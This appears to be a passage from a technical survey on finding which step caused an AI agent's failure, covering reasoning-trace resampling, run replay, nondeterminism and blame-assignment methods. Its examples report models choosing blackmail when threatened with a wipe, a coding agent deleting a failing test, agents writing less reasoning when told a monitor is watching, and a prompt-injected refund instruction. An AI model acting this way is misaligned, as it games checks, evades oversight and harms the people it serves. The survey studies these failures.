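Alex still faces the threat after we remove the sentences about survival, because the email announcing the 5pm wipe is still in the prompt. To find out whether the prospect of being wiped leads to blackmail, we would have to change the emails and compare the outcomes.

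### Sentences written by hand and by the model

Researchers can add a sentence instead of removing one. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern and similar thoughts that might deter a model from blackmail. Some insertions were on-policy, meaning the model could plausibly have written them at that point. To get these, the researchers had the model write many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning. The other insertions were written by hand, or taken from a different model or another trace by the same model.

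The on-policy insertions changed outcomes much more, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail entirely. The other three types had effects close to zero on average. The researchers also classified what happened in the text immediately after each insertion:

| Inserted sentence | No effect | Acknowledged, same plan | Plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
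| From another trace by the same model | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| On-policy | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |

The models ignored handwritten sentences about twice as often as on-policy ones. But the two types changed the plan at nearly the same rate, so the immediate reaction explains little of the large difference in outcomes. The models may have followed the handwritten sentences briefly and then returned to their original plan. The classification would have missed this because it covered only the 128 characters after each insertion, about two lines of text.

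These results affect how we should read older experiments. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, an influential 2023 paper by Tamera Lanham and colleagues, tested whether models rely on the reasoning they write, in part by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changed. A changed answer showed that the text mattered, but an unchanged one could mean either that the model ignored its reasoning or that it detected a problem and corrected it. Such tests therefore probably understate how much models use their reasoning.

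Wei and colleagues cite Lanham's study as evidence that larger models may rely less on their written reasoning than smaller ones. Part of that difference could arise because larger models are better at spotting planted mistakes. Repeating the tests with on-policy replacements would help separate the two explanations.

There is a good objection to the on-policy method, however. A language model's probabilities for what comes next depend only on the text so far. If the preceding text and the inserted sentence are the same, every continuation is equally likely whether a researcher typed the sentence or the model sampled it. Being on-policy therefore has no effect of its own, and the larger effects must come from differences in what the sentences say or where they occur.

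A sampled sentence of doubt may also contain a specific reason or an alternative plan, since the filter checks only that it is close enough to the intended meaning. The method also selects moments at which the model was already close to changing course, because there is no on-policy sentence to insert where the model would never produce a sentence of doubt. The published examples of doubt are nearly identical across the four types, all variations on "I'm not sure", which suggests that context matters more than wording.

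Macar and colleagues repeated the experiment at randomly chosen positions and found similar results. This answers the worry that they had picked unusually influential positions, but a random position can still lack a suitable on-policy sentence. A fairer comparison would insert a handwritten sentence at the points where an on-policy one was available and match its specific content.

On-policy insertions are better for learning what a thought does when it occurs naturally. But if a developer plans to add a fixed warning to every trace, the relevant result is the one for handwritten insertions, which suggests that the warning would have little effect.

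### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

All of these methods study written reasoning, and the newest models can do a lot without it. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. In one of its tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model tested earlier had got beyond problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

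Another group reached a similar figure with a wider range of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) estimates that, without written reasoning, the model succeeds half the time on tasks that are probably 15 to 40 minutes long, though the length could be as short as 8 minutes or as long as an hour. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all the tasks available. This length had previously been doubling roughly every year, according to *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by Ward, Gould and Woodruff.

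The trend is likely to continue if models keep improving at predicting text. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models that predict text better before any reasoning training also tend to reason better without writing out their steps. Some changes to the network's design also improve this unwritten reasoning.

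Suppose a model works out that the answer is 19 while reading the question, then writes 60 sentences of explanation. Every sentence would score close to zero in a resampling experiment, because the answer would be 19 whatever the model wrote. Those scores would be correct, but you couldn't tell from them what produced the answer. A sentence can also affect the answer for reasons unrelated to its meaning, because the network does more computation with each extra token. Replacing the sentence changes that computation as well as the words.

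Some tasks still require written steps. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained small 12-layer networks to follow chains of facts, such as from a person to an employer to a city. The networks answered every question about unfamiliar names correctly with written steps and none without them. But early in training, networks taught to write steps often gave correct answers while skipping or contradicting those steps. So even in a network trained to produce a trace, the answer can come to depend on that trace only gradually.

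Macar and colleagues defend their blackmail results with a similar argument. They suggest that in a complex situation, a model has to write down its goals and conclusions because it can't do all the reasoning in one pass through the network. This seems reasonable for the four models they studied. It is a less safe assumption for a model like GPT-6 Astra, because deciding to send a threatening email takes a person far less than 40 minutes.

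A model's reasoning trace can also depend on what the prompt says about who will read it. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI found its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitoring program was watching. An investigator should therefore keep any such notice in the prompt when resampling, or the new traces may include reasoning that was left unwritten in the original run.

Before sampling thousands of continuations, it makes sense to ask the model the same question many times with no reasoning allowed. If it gives the same answer nearly every time, the sentences of the trace are unlikely to explain that answer, and the investigator would learn more by varying the prompt.

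## Restoring and replaying an agent run

Restoring an agent run takes more than copying its text, because each step may have changed files, started programs or altered records on another company's server. Suppose we want to change the error message at step 19 of the run that ended with a deleted test. Everything that can affect later steps has to be as it was at step 19, or the new run may differ from the old one for reasons unrelated to our change.

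### What has to be restored

The message history is the easiest part to restore, since a complete log contains it. Files are harder because running programs depend on them. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeltaBox* that if we restore only the files, a program that is still running has contents in memory that are no longer on disk, and if we restore only the program, it works on files that later steps have changed. In the first case, for example, a test server that loaded the date function at step 18 might keep testing that version after we restore the one from step 10.

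Services on other machines cause a similar mismatch. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, give the example of an agent that corrects records in an online database and writes a local report about the corrections. Restoring the local machine removes the report but leaves the corrected records. They compared four systems that save and restore an agent's isolated workspace, and none covered remote services. Planarian handles some remote services by recording a compensating action for each change, such as writing the old values back into a database. This works only if the service offers a way to undo the change.

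Tools like Planarian are mainly meant to help agents recover from mistakes, so after returning an agent to an earlier point, they give it a note on what went wrong. *AgentRewind* (2026) has the agent write a memory of failed ideas before it goes back. For a causal experiment, investigators need to leave these notes out, or the restored agent has information that the original agent didn't have at step 19.

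The state of the random number generator is easy to forget. A program that uses random numbers usually takes them from a fixed sequence. Restoring the program exactly requires both the seed, which determines the sequence, and the position, which is how far along the sequence the program has got.

### Three ways to get back to a step

A **snapshot** saves the state at a given moment. DeltaBox restores one in about 2 milliseconds, while copying the files back, restarting the agent and repeating its earlier actions took 14.2 seconds. But a snapshot can omit part of the state, and a restore can fail without an error. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, the program kept using a version in memory instead. They noticed only because they compared the restored contents with the originals.

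An agent run may not continue exactly as before, even when restored from a snapshot of the whole virtual machine. UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* describes an identifier that changes whenever someone restores or copies a machine, so that software can detect this and choose new random seeds. This helps keep two copies from generating the same secret keys, but it also prevents exact replay.

**Re-execution** starts from a clean environment and repeats the recorded actions without asking the model again, so nobody has to list what to save. It fails if an action has a different result the second time, for example because a package has a new version. Guanghui Min and colleagues used re-execution at 590 points in agent runs and checked that both versions of each experiment had the same fingerprint of the recorded commands. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that identical commands can still lead to different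 states. Their small tests of the same environment found no mismatches, but nobody has compared the states at those 590 points.

With **cached results**, the third option, the investigator restarts the agent program but answers its requests from the log. SymTrace, a system from *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), checks each request against the recorded one and stops at the first mismatch. At a chosen step, it switches to the live model and tools. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) lets developers choose which calls to answer from the record and which to run live, so they can test new code on an old failure.

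Cached results restore what the agent saw but not the changes it made. Replaying a logged "file saved" result doesn't recreate the file, for example, so files need to be restored separately before the live part of the run begins. The agent may also make a request that has no match in the log, which is likely after an intervention, so *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends an explicit rule for such requests.

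Luan and colleagues tried SymTrace on 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems. It reproduced the original failure in 81% of attempts, compared with 68% when they reran the whole task. The advantage was 10 percentage points when the replay covered two or three recorded events, and 26 points when it covered at least nine. Some failures didn't recur because the outside world had changed. In one run, Wikipedia's server had answered the original request normally but returned a "too many requests" error when the request was replayed.

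### Identical snapshots that continued differently

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether a run restored from a snapshot that looks perfect also continues correctly. They used AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents fill hidden slots in a grid by calling tools. They replaced the model with a script containing the right answers, so the model couldn't cause any differences. Tool calls failed at random 5% or 20% of the time, and the script made up to ten attempts per slot.

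Their snapshots had already passed demanding tests. With random failures switched off, restored copies matched in all 144 checks. The comparison also caught all 45 changes that the researchers deliberately made to single fields. They then took snapshots at 24 points, restored them into new processes with the original seed and compared what happened next with the live run:

| Comparison | Differences at 5% failure | Differences at 20% failure |
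|---|---|---|
| Two fresh runs with the same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Live run and re-execution of the recorded beginning | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Live run and restored snapshot, same seed | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Live run and snapshot restored with the random stream's position | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Five restored copies with each other, same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Final grades, in any version | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

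The snapshots were identical byte for byte, but they didn't contain the position in the random stream. Suppose the seed produces 0.62, 0.03, 0.41 and 0.88, and a call fails if its number is below 0.05. The live run made two calls before the snapshot, so its next two calls use 0.41 and 0.88 and both succeed. A restored copy restarts the sequence, so its first two calls use 0.62 and 0.03, and the second fails.

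Every copy restored from the snapshot has the same error, so comparing the copies with each other can't reveal it. They have to be compared with a run that didn't come from the snapshot, either the live run or one rebuilt by re-execution. Re-execution worked here because repeating the earlier calls also moved the random stream to the right position. Using the same seed without the right position was hardly better than using unrelated random numbers, which would have produced differences in about 45% and 84% of states.

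The final grade didn't reveal the problem because the script kept retrying. Even at a 20% failure rate, the chance of ten failures in a row is about one in ten million, so nearly every run would end with the right answer. A language model might instead change its plan after a failed call, which could change the grade, but the experiment didn't test this.

The researchers added the five-copy comparison and the separate seed for each state after seeing earlier results. I would normally be more suspicious of such additions, but here the differences had a simple cause, and restoring the position removed all of them.

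 Their result also doesn't show that the repaired snapshot is complete, only that nothing else affected this script.

Only a single-run counterfactual needs the random number generator's original position. For an average over many continuations, each copy needs a new seed, because otherwise a hundred continuations could all receive the same sequence of tool failures. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, similarly advises customers to generate random values after a machine starts, since machines started from one image share the same initial state.

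### Why hosted models vary at temperature 0

Temperature controls how randomly the sampler chooses each token. At temperature 0, the sampler always takes the most likely token and uses no random numbers, but the same prompt can still produce different text.

Replaying a model call can give a different output because computers round numbers, which makes the order of addition matter. If a computer keeps three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 disappears in rounding, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. One user's output therefore depends on how busy the server is. Rerunning an identical batch gives an identical result.

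The lab asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 responses. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the lab changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 responses were identical.

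These changes happen when two tokens are almost equally likely. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's choices when it processed texts one at a time and in batches of 32. The top choice changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, always where the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart. Repeating the one-at-a-time run produced no changes. At that rate of 0.19%, a 1,000-token answer would have about an 85% chance of containing at least one change if the changes were independent.

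They also found that the effect can happen to disappear at some text lengths. One model gave identical scores at every batch size they tried for texts of 512 tokens, but not for texts of 384 tokens. A quick test at one length could therefore make a server look deterministic when it isn't.

A single different token can change whether an agent completes its task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs at temperature 0 that were identical for 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and failed the task, while the second searched a whole directory and succeeded.

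Setting the temperature to 0 for replay can change the behaviour under study. One coding agent solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0, but 20.4% at 0. Its scores varied as much between runs at 0 as they did at 1.0.

Exact replay is possible on a server that the investigator controls. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), it requires a seed to fix the sampler's random draws and software that is insensitive to batch size to fix the arithmetic. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a server mode that does both, with an average slowdown of 34%. The mode uses the same Gumbel rule as Chatzi and colleagues, so it also works above temperature 0. At its release, it didn't support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. It is simpler to run a local model on one request at a time,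 and Shah found that this setup replays exactly with a fixed seed.

With hosted models, investigators usually have to compare many runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reproduced 34 of 34 calls on their own server but 0 of 4 through an outside provider. Four calls are very few, and the provider may have ignored the seed, so the result doesn't show that arithmetic caused the failures.

### Checks before interpreting a replay

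1. Run an unedited control. Restore the state, change nothing, let the agent continue and compare the result with the live run or a re-execution.
2. Report the agreement rate. For exact replay, this is the share of continuations or calls that match. For averages, it is the difference between restored and live outcomes, with an acceptable margin chosen in advance. Even 24 matches out of 24 would leave room for a true mismatch rate of up to 14% in a random sample.
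3. Measure the noise floor by repeating the unedited run. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each at temperature 0, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. A single failure after an edit would have meant very little.
4. Try a placebo edit, such as replacing a passage with irrelevant text of the same length. If this changes the outcome as much as the real edit does, the content of the passage probably isn't the reason.

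Actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or making a payment, need mocked tools in all of these runs, including the controls. A mocked tool returns a simulated reply without performing the action. A changed reply may not reach the agent, so this is worth checking. In the experimental intervention mode of *NovaFabric* (2026), a program that records agent runs, a substituted model response reaches the rerun, but a substituted tool result changes only the saved output. Someone who changed the error message at step 19 this way would find no effect because the agent never saw the new message.

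### How many reruns are enough?

Suppose that the agent fails in 50% of unedited continuations, and we want to detect a fall to 35% after an edit. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two failure rates and n the number of runs in each group. The standard error of the difference is the square root of [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the difference should be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives:

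n = 2.8² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.15² = 7.84 × 0.4775 / 0.0225 = 166.4

We therefore need 167 runs in each group, or 334 in total. Larger effects take far fewer runs and smaller ones far more:

| Failure rate after the edit | Runs in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% | 36 |
| 35% | 167 |
| 45% | 1,561 |

With only 20 runs in each group, the standard error would be about 15 percentage points, as large as the effect itself.

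These numbers apply only to continuations from one restored state. A claim about an agent in general needs many states from many tasks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp planned an experiment with 288 states from 144 tasks and three continuations of each state per group. Because runs of the same task tend to resemble each other, they estimated that the 864 runs in each group would be equivalent to only 400 to 550 independent ones, enough to detect a difference of 8 to 10 percentage points.

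### A proposed reporting standard

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who attributes an agent's failure to something in its history should support the claim by restoring the run, editing only that item, and letting the agent continue. They accept an estimate without this experiment if the estimation method has proved accurate on cases where someone ran the experiment. Whoever makes the claim should also report a **replay certificate**, which is the measured rate of agreement between restored and reference runs. A claim about one run requires exact agreement, while a claim about averages requires outcomes to agree within a margin fixed beforehand.

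None of the replay methods they reviewed reports such a certificate. Shah's Causal Agent Replay, which scores steps by resampling them, comes close by proposing a match rate, but the paper gives no figure for it. SymTrace, which they don't discuss, verified every event it replayed, but it checks only requests and recorded results, so it would miss a difference in a file that the agent hadn't yet read.

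The standard may be stricter than some comparisons need. If the edited and unedited runs start from the same restored state, comparing them is valid even if that state differs slightly from the original. The certificate is needed to justify applying the result to the run that failed.

There is still little evidence for the standard. The 24-state experiment used no model, so it shows that replay can go wrong but not how often this changes a conclusion about a real agent. The planned experiment with models has not taken place. The literature review is also limited because two AI agents classified the 41 papers from summaries, and they disagreed about how many restored a working state in the middle of a run (one counted one paper, the other three).

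## Dividing responsibility among the steps of a failed run

Investigators who can rerun an agent from any step can measure how much each step mattered to a failure. Dividing responsibility based on those measurements is a separate problem, because a failure may require two mistakes together, and an early mistake may make a later one almost inevitable. Investigators commonly skip the reruns and have another language model read the transcript and name the faulty step.

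### An AI judge reads the transcript

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced this task with Who&When, a dataset of failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Experts marked the decisive step of each failure, the earliest step whose correction alone would have led to success. The best judge found the right step only about 14% of the time.

Later systems did much better. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives the best published results as 52% on the 126 runs from automatically generated systems and 28% on the 58 runs from hand-built ones. *AgenTracer* describes a specialised model with 8 billion parameters, trained on replayed failures and planted errors, that beat much larger general models on Who&When by up to 18%.

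An expert's label is still a guess about what would have happened if the step had been corrected. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 successor, got its labels by causing the failures. It replayed a successful run up to some step, planted one error there and let the agent continue. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, it kept only the runs that then failed, which left 12,326 failures with a known error. This doesn't quite guarantee that the planted error caused the failure, because an agent that succeeded once may fail on a second try even without it.

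In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested three general-purpose models as judges on 311 of these failures, all from an agent playing a 30-step text game. GPT-4.1 found the planted error in 58.8% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and OpenAI's o3 in 56.3%. Picking a step at random would find it in about 3%.

But planted errors can be easy to spot from superficial clues. A simple classifier that looked at the words of one step at a time, without seeing the task or the other steps, found the error in all 311 runs. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the error, which was an even easier clue. Small models trained on these labels scored almost 100%, then lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. The three general judges didn't depend on the clue in this way. Two of them were also tested with the added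 reasoning and lost at most 9 points, and rewording the error barely changed their scores. The judges' scores of 56% to 59% therefore probably reflect a real ability to locate errors, but only planted ones.

Methods can rank differently on natural errors than on planted ones. On another benchmark, AFTraj, a similar one-step classifier found 66% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of the planted errors and 55% of the natural ones. The two methods tied overall only because of the proportion of planted errors in the test.

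### Failures with several defensible answers

Experts who read the same transcript often disagree about what went wrong. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently review 289 failed runs and mark every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16% were marked by all three, and 56% were marked by just one. Some disagreements were about strategy. For example, one expert might think the agents should have searched the web first, while another might accept starting with code.

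Their benchmark, MP-Bench, therefore has judges rank the steps. Each judge reads the run three times, and the score compares the steps it marks most often with those the experts marked most often (1 is a perfect match). Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on long runs from hand-built systems, where random rankings scored 0.13, and 0.79 on short runs from automatically generated systems, where random rankings scored 0.31. In and colleagues conclude that models had seemed bad at this task mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer.

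This is partly convincing. Scoring against a single label does penalize reasonable answers, but a ranking score of 0.44 isn't comparable with an accuracy of 14%. The experts hadn't rerun anything either, so a judge could agree with them perfectly and share their mistakes.

Labelling conventions can also largely determine which step is blamed. Naagarajan and Streif studied customer-service agents whose typical failure was to give up and hand the customer to a human. Their labels put the decisive step at the point of giving up unless an earlier action had made success impossible. On three groups of these failures, always naming the last step, which requires no reading of the run, matched the labels 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. They also searched 596 failures for a change to the database after which even the correct actions could no longer reach the goal. Only 66 (11%) contained one, and on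 failures of this kind, naming the last step was hardly better than chance.

### Redrawing one decision at a time

Causal Agent Replay, the open-source tool that Shah published in June 2026, uses experiments instead of a judge's opinion. It offers five interventions. For the coding agent that deleted a failing test at step 20, they could be:

- **Redraw a decision:** let the same model choose again at step 20, with the same prompt.
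- **Force an action:** make the agent ask the user about the test.
- **Replace a result:** change the error message that came back at step 19.
- **Edit the history:** correct the misreading from step 3 in the prompt.
- **Change the model:** let a different model take over from step 20.

After the intervention, the tool lets the agent continue on its own many times and records how often the run fails. To attribute a failure, the tool resamples each step in turn, keeping all earlier steps as recorded. Each step's effect is 1, the value assigned to the recorded failure, minus the failure rate in the reruns.

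Shah's main example is a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Suppose, using an invented figure, that a redrawn decision leads to a refund 40% of the time and that the other steps follow automatically. Rerunning from the decision then has an effect of 0.60. Rerunning from the lookup also has an effect of 0.60, although the lookup was harmless, because the model makes the decision again. These are total effects, so an early step gets credit for later decisions, as in Mahale's four-step chain.

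Shah attributes the failure to the latest step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero, and calls this step the **point of commitment**. Rerunning from the refund command has no effect because the agent has already decided, so the rule correctly picks the decision.

However, the answer depends on how many reruns we do. With a simple bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing from the observed results, at least 4 reruns must succeed for the 95% interval to exclude zero, whether we do 20 reruns or 200. If the agent recovers 5% of the time from some late step, we will nearly always miss that step with 20 reruns and nearly always find it with 200. More reruns can therefore lead us to blame a later step that hardly matters.

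We can avoid this by giving each step its own effect minus the effect of the next step. In the refund example, the lookup gets 0.60 − 0.60 = 0, the decision gets 0.60 − 0 = 0.60, and the other steps get 0. This needs no extra reruns or cut-off.

### A failure that needs two errors

Suppose an agent pays a customer the wrong amount only if it reads an outdated policy and then skips a final check. In the recorded run, it did both. If we resample either decision, the model repeats the mistake at that step 30% of the time, regardless of what happened at the other step.

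Rerunning from the policy step redraws both decisions, so the run fails with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and the effect is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. Rerunning from the check keeps the outdated policy, so the run fails with probability 0.3 and the effect is 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, but redrawing both decisions lowers the failure rate by only 0.91. The sum is too large because both reruns include a new chance to perform the check.

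Shah's rule assigns all the blame to the skipped check, because that is the last step at which a new decision would help. But the failure depended just as much on the outdated policy. If the agent had made the same two errors in the opposite order, the rule would have assigned all the blame to the policy.

The **Shapley value**, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members, treats the two errors equally. Let v(S) be the failure rate when the steps in the set S keep their recorded decisions and the model redraws the others. Then:

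- v(neither) = 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09
- v(policy) = 0.3
- v(check) = 0.3
- v(both) = 1

Now restore the recorded decisions one at a time, in each possible order, and note how much each one raises the failure rate:

| Order | Added by the policy step | Added by the check |
|---|---|---|
| Policy first | 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 |
| Check first | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 | 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 |
| Average | 0.455 | 0.455 |

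The shares are equal and add up to 0.91, the true total. We get the first row by subtracting neighbouring effects. It also adds up to 0.91, but the check's share is more than three times the policy step's.

A run of 20 steps has more than a million such sets, so Shah's program samples random orders and follows each one with its reverse. It measures v(S) again every time a set comes up, because reusing stored values would make the results look more certain than they are. Even so, with 50 orders and 20 reruns per set, a 20-step run takes about 20,000 reruns, compared with 400 for redrawing each step separately.

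Shah tested the Shapley estimates on a simulated system with this structure and a third, irrelevant step, and got 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. In another simulation, with one important step out of three, the point-of-commitment rule found the right step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that Shah validated the tool only on these two simulated systems. The tests show that the program calculates correctly when the answer is known, but they can't show that the answer is useful for a real agent, whose decisions depend on one another and whose reruns vary in length.

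Equal shares also leave out something a developer would want to know. Suppose instead that the agent enters a wrong amount and then a wrong account number, and either error is enough to spoil the payment. With the same 30% chances, the comparison is:

| | Both errors needed | Either error enough |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of rerunning from the earlier step | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Effect of rerunning from the later step | 0.70 | 0 |
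| Step blamed by the point-of-commitment rule | Later | Earlier |
| Shapley value of each step | 0.455 | 0.245 |
| Result of correcting one error and keeping the other | Success | Failure |

The Shapley values are equal in both columns, but one correction is enough in the first and useless in the second. To tell the cases apart, we need the separate values of v(S), which are lost in the averaging.

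It is hard to say how often real failures need two errors. *VERSE* (2026) reports that planting two faults together turned 81% of solved runs into failures, more than either fault did alone. But that could happen without any interaction between the faults, since two faults that each independently caused 56% of runs to fail would together cause about 81% to fail.

### The chance of success after each step

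In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restored real failed coding runs at many of their steps, let the agent continue between 8 and 32 times from each, and recorded how often it solved the task. The chance of success starts at the agent's usual rate for the task and ends at 0. They measured each step's responsibility as the drop in that chance at the step. In the example of the outdated policy, the chance of success falls from 0.91 to 0.70 and then to 0.

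They did this for 47 failed runs by one Qwen model, using an average of 331 continuations per run, and gave the same runs to four AI judges: GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3. For 66% of the mistakes that the judges named, the chance of success didn't drop at that step. Only 7 of 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. More than a quarter of the labels pointed to steps after the run was already practically lost. The two GPT-6 judges also found a mistake in 8 out of 10 successful runs.

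These results are bad for the judges, but two things make them look worse than they are. Shen and colleagues based most of the comparisons on 16 continuations before the step and 16 after it, so the standard error of a drop could be as high as 0.18. Many small drops would have been invisible. (Large ones were rare in any case: only 4 of the 95 steps they tested this way had a drop of 0.2 or more.)

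Another problem is that a drop compares each step only with what the agent usually does. Suppose an agent misreads a certain page of documentation every time. Its chance of success is then just as low before the misreading as after it, so the drop is 0. A judge who identified the misreading would still be right that it was a mistake and that correcting it would help. Shen and colleagues chose this standard because they wanted to know when an agent should start again, and a restart can't fix an error that the agent always makes. But a developer who wants to improve the agent needs to know about those errors.

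### Steps that can't occur separately

The Shapley calculation assumes that we can combine the recorded decision at one step with new decisions at all the others. This assumption was harmless for the policy and the check, because neither depended on the other, but it is less reasonable for the agent that deleted a test.

Suppose a redrawn step 3 repeats the misreading 20% of the time. The agent later deletes the test in 60% of runs with the misreading and 5% of runs without it. (These numbers are also invented, and we consider only steps 3 and 20.) If the model redraws both decisions, it deletes the test with probability 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16. If we keep only the misreading, the probability is 0.60. If we keep only the deletion, the probability is 1, because we have forced the agent to delete the test.

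| Order | Added by the misreading | Added by the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading first | 0.60 − 0.16 = 0.44 | 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 |
| Deletion first | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.62 |

The deletion gets almost three times as much responsibility as the misreading. Much of its share comes from the second row, where we force the deletion before we know whether the agent will misread anything. In 80% of those reruns the agent doesn't misread anything and the test usually passes, so the agent would have had almost no reason to delete the test. The average therefore depends heavily on runs that would hardly ever occur.

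Other combinations make no sense. If the recorded step 12 edits a file that the agent created at step 7, and a redrawn step 7 creates no file, the program can't carry out step 12 as recorded. It has to skip the command, let it fail or invent a file, and each choice gives a different value for the set.

We could count only the order in which the steps happened. Each kept decision then follows the history that led to it. The misreading gets 0.44 and the deletion 0.40, the same values as Shen and colleagues' drops. The disadvantage is that a step's share can depend on its position alone, as we saw when this order gave 0.21 to one of two independent errors and 0.70 to the other. This seems the smaller problem for agent runs, since most steps depend heavily on earlier ones. Shapley averaging is easier to defend for components that can vary separately, such as two documents that the agent received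 before it started.

### Repairs that rescue a run

An investigator can also try to correct a decision instead of redrawing it. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) holds a step responsible if some small change to it turns the failure into a success. A language model that is given information about the failure proposes three corrections for the step, and the step is held responsible if at least one of them succeeds. CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs this way (42.7%).

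DoVer, a method that Ming Ma and colleagues published in 2025, is for systems in which one agent directs several others. As Bonagiri and colleagues describe it, DoVer divides the run wherever the directing agent makes a new plan and uses the log to form a hypothesis about the failure. It then tests the hypothesis by changing a plan or a message at a saved step and resuming the run. Stating the hypothesis first is good practice because, if the correction makes no difference, the result counts against a particular explanation.

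A successful correction is harder to interpret, because it can fix the run without undoing the cause of the failure. At step 12, the coding agent might have made a sensible edit. If we replace that edit with a command to reread the documentation, the agent may notice its misreading and finish the task properly. Step 12 would then count as responsible, even though nothing went wrong there.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) discusses an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy or correcting the refund would rescue the run, and the benchmark accepts either answer. It gives an AI model the transcript of a failed run in a simulated online shop and lets it replace one action. The original agent then continues from that action five times. The score is how much more often these continuations succeed than five that keep the original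 action.

Across 62 failed runs, repairs by Grok 4.7 raised the success rate by 51 percentage points and those by GPT-6 Astra raised it by 43, though none of the differences between the 13 models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In one 44-step run, a required email was missing or incomplete. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded at least four times out of five, compared with once when it sent the original. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5 instead made the agent look up an order at step 34, and it then succeeded three times out of five, compared with none when step 34 was left unchanged. We can't tell from these success rates where the trouble began.

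The comparison with the original action is essential. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at random steps and changed nothing, 28% of the continuations succeeded. If every run had that chance, at least one of three useless corrections would be followed by success 62% of the time. According to Canale and Soulis, none of the earlier replay methods they reviewed, including CausalFlow, reports such a control at the same step.

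CausalFlow's results also call for caution because Bonagiri and colleagues executed the changed runs only for short Python programming tasks. For mathematics, web search and medical questions, they relied on predicted outcomes. The published counts for the Python tasks don't add up either, with 523 successes and 488 failures among 947 tasks. On these tasks, having the model revise its own answer repaired 80% of failures, while CausalFlow repaired 41%. The revisions were larger and didn't identify any faulty step. A high repair rate is useful to someone who wants working programs, but it doesn't measure how well a method finds causes.

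### The earliest error or the decisive one

For the agent that deleted the test, the methods lead to different answers:

| Definition of the responsible step | Step |
|---|---|
| Earliest step whose correction would usually prevent the failure (Who&When) | 3 |
| Largest drop in the chance of success (Shen and colleagues) | 3, narrowly |
| Last step at which a new decision would help (Shah) | 20 |
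| Largest Shapley value | 20 |
| Any step at which some correction rescues the run (CausalFlow) | 3, 20 and probably several in between |
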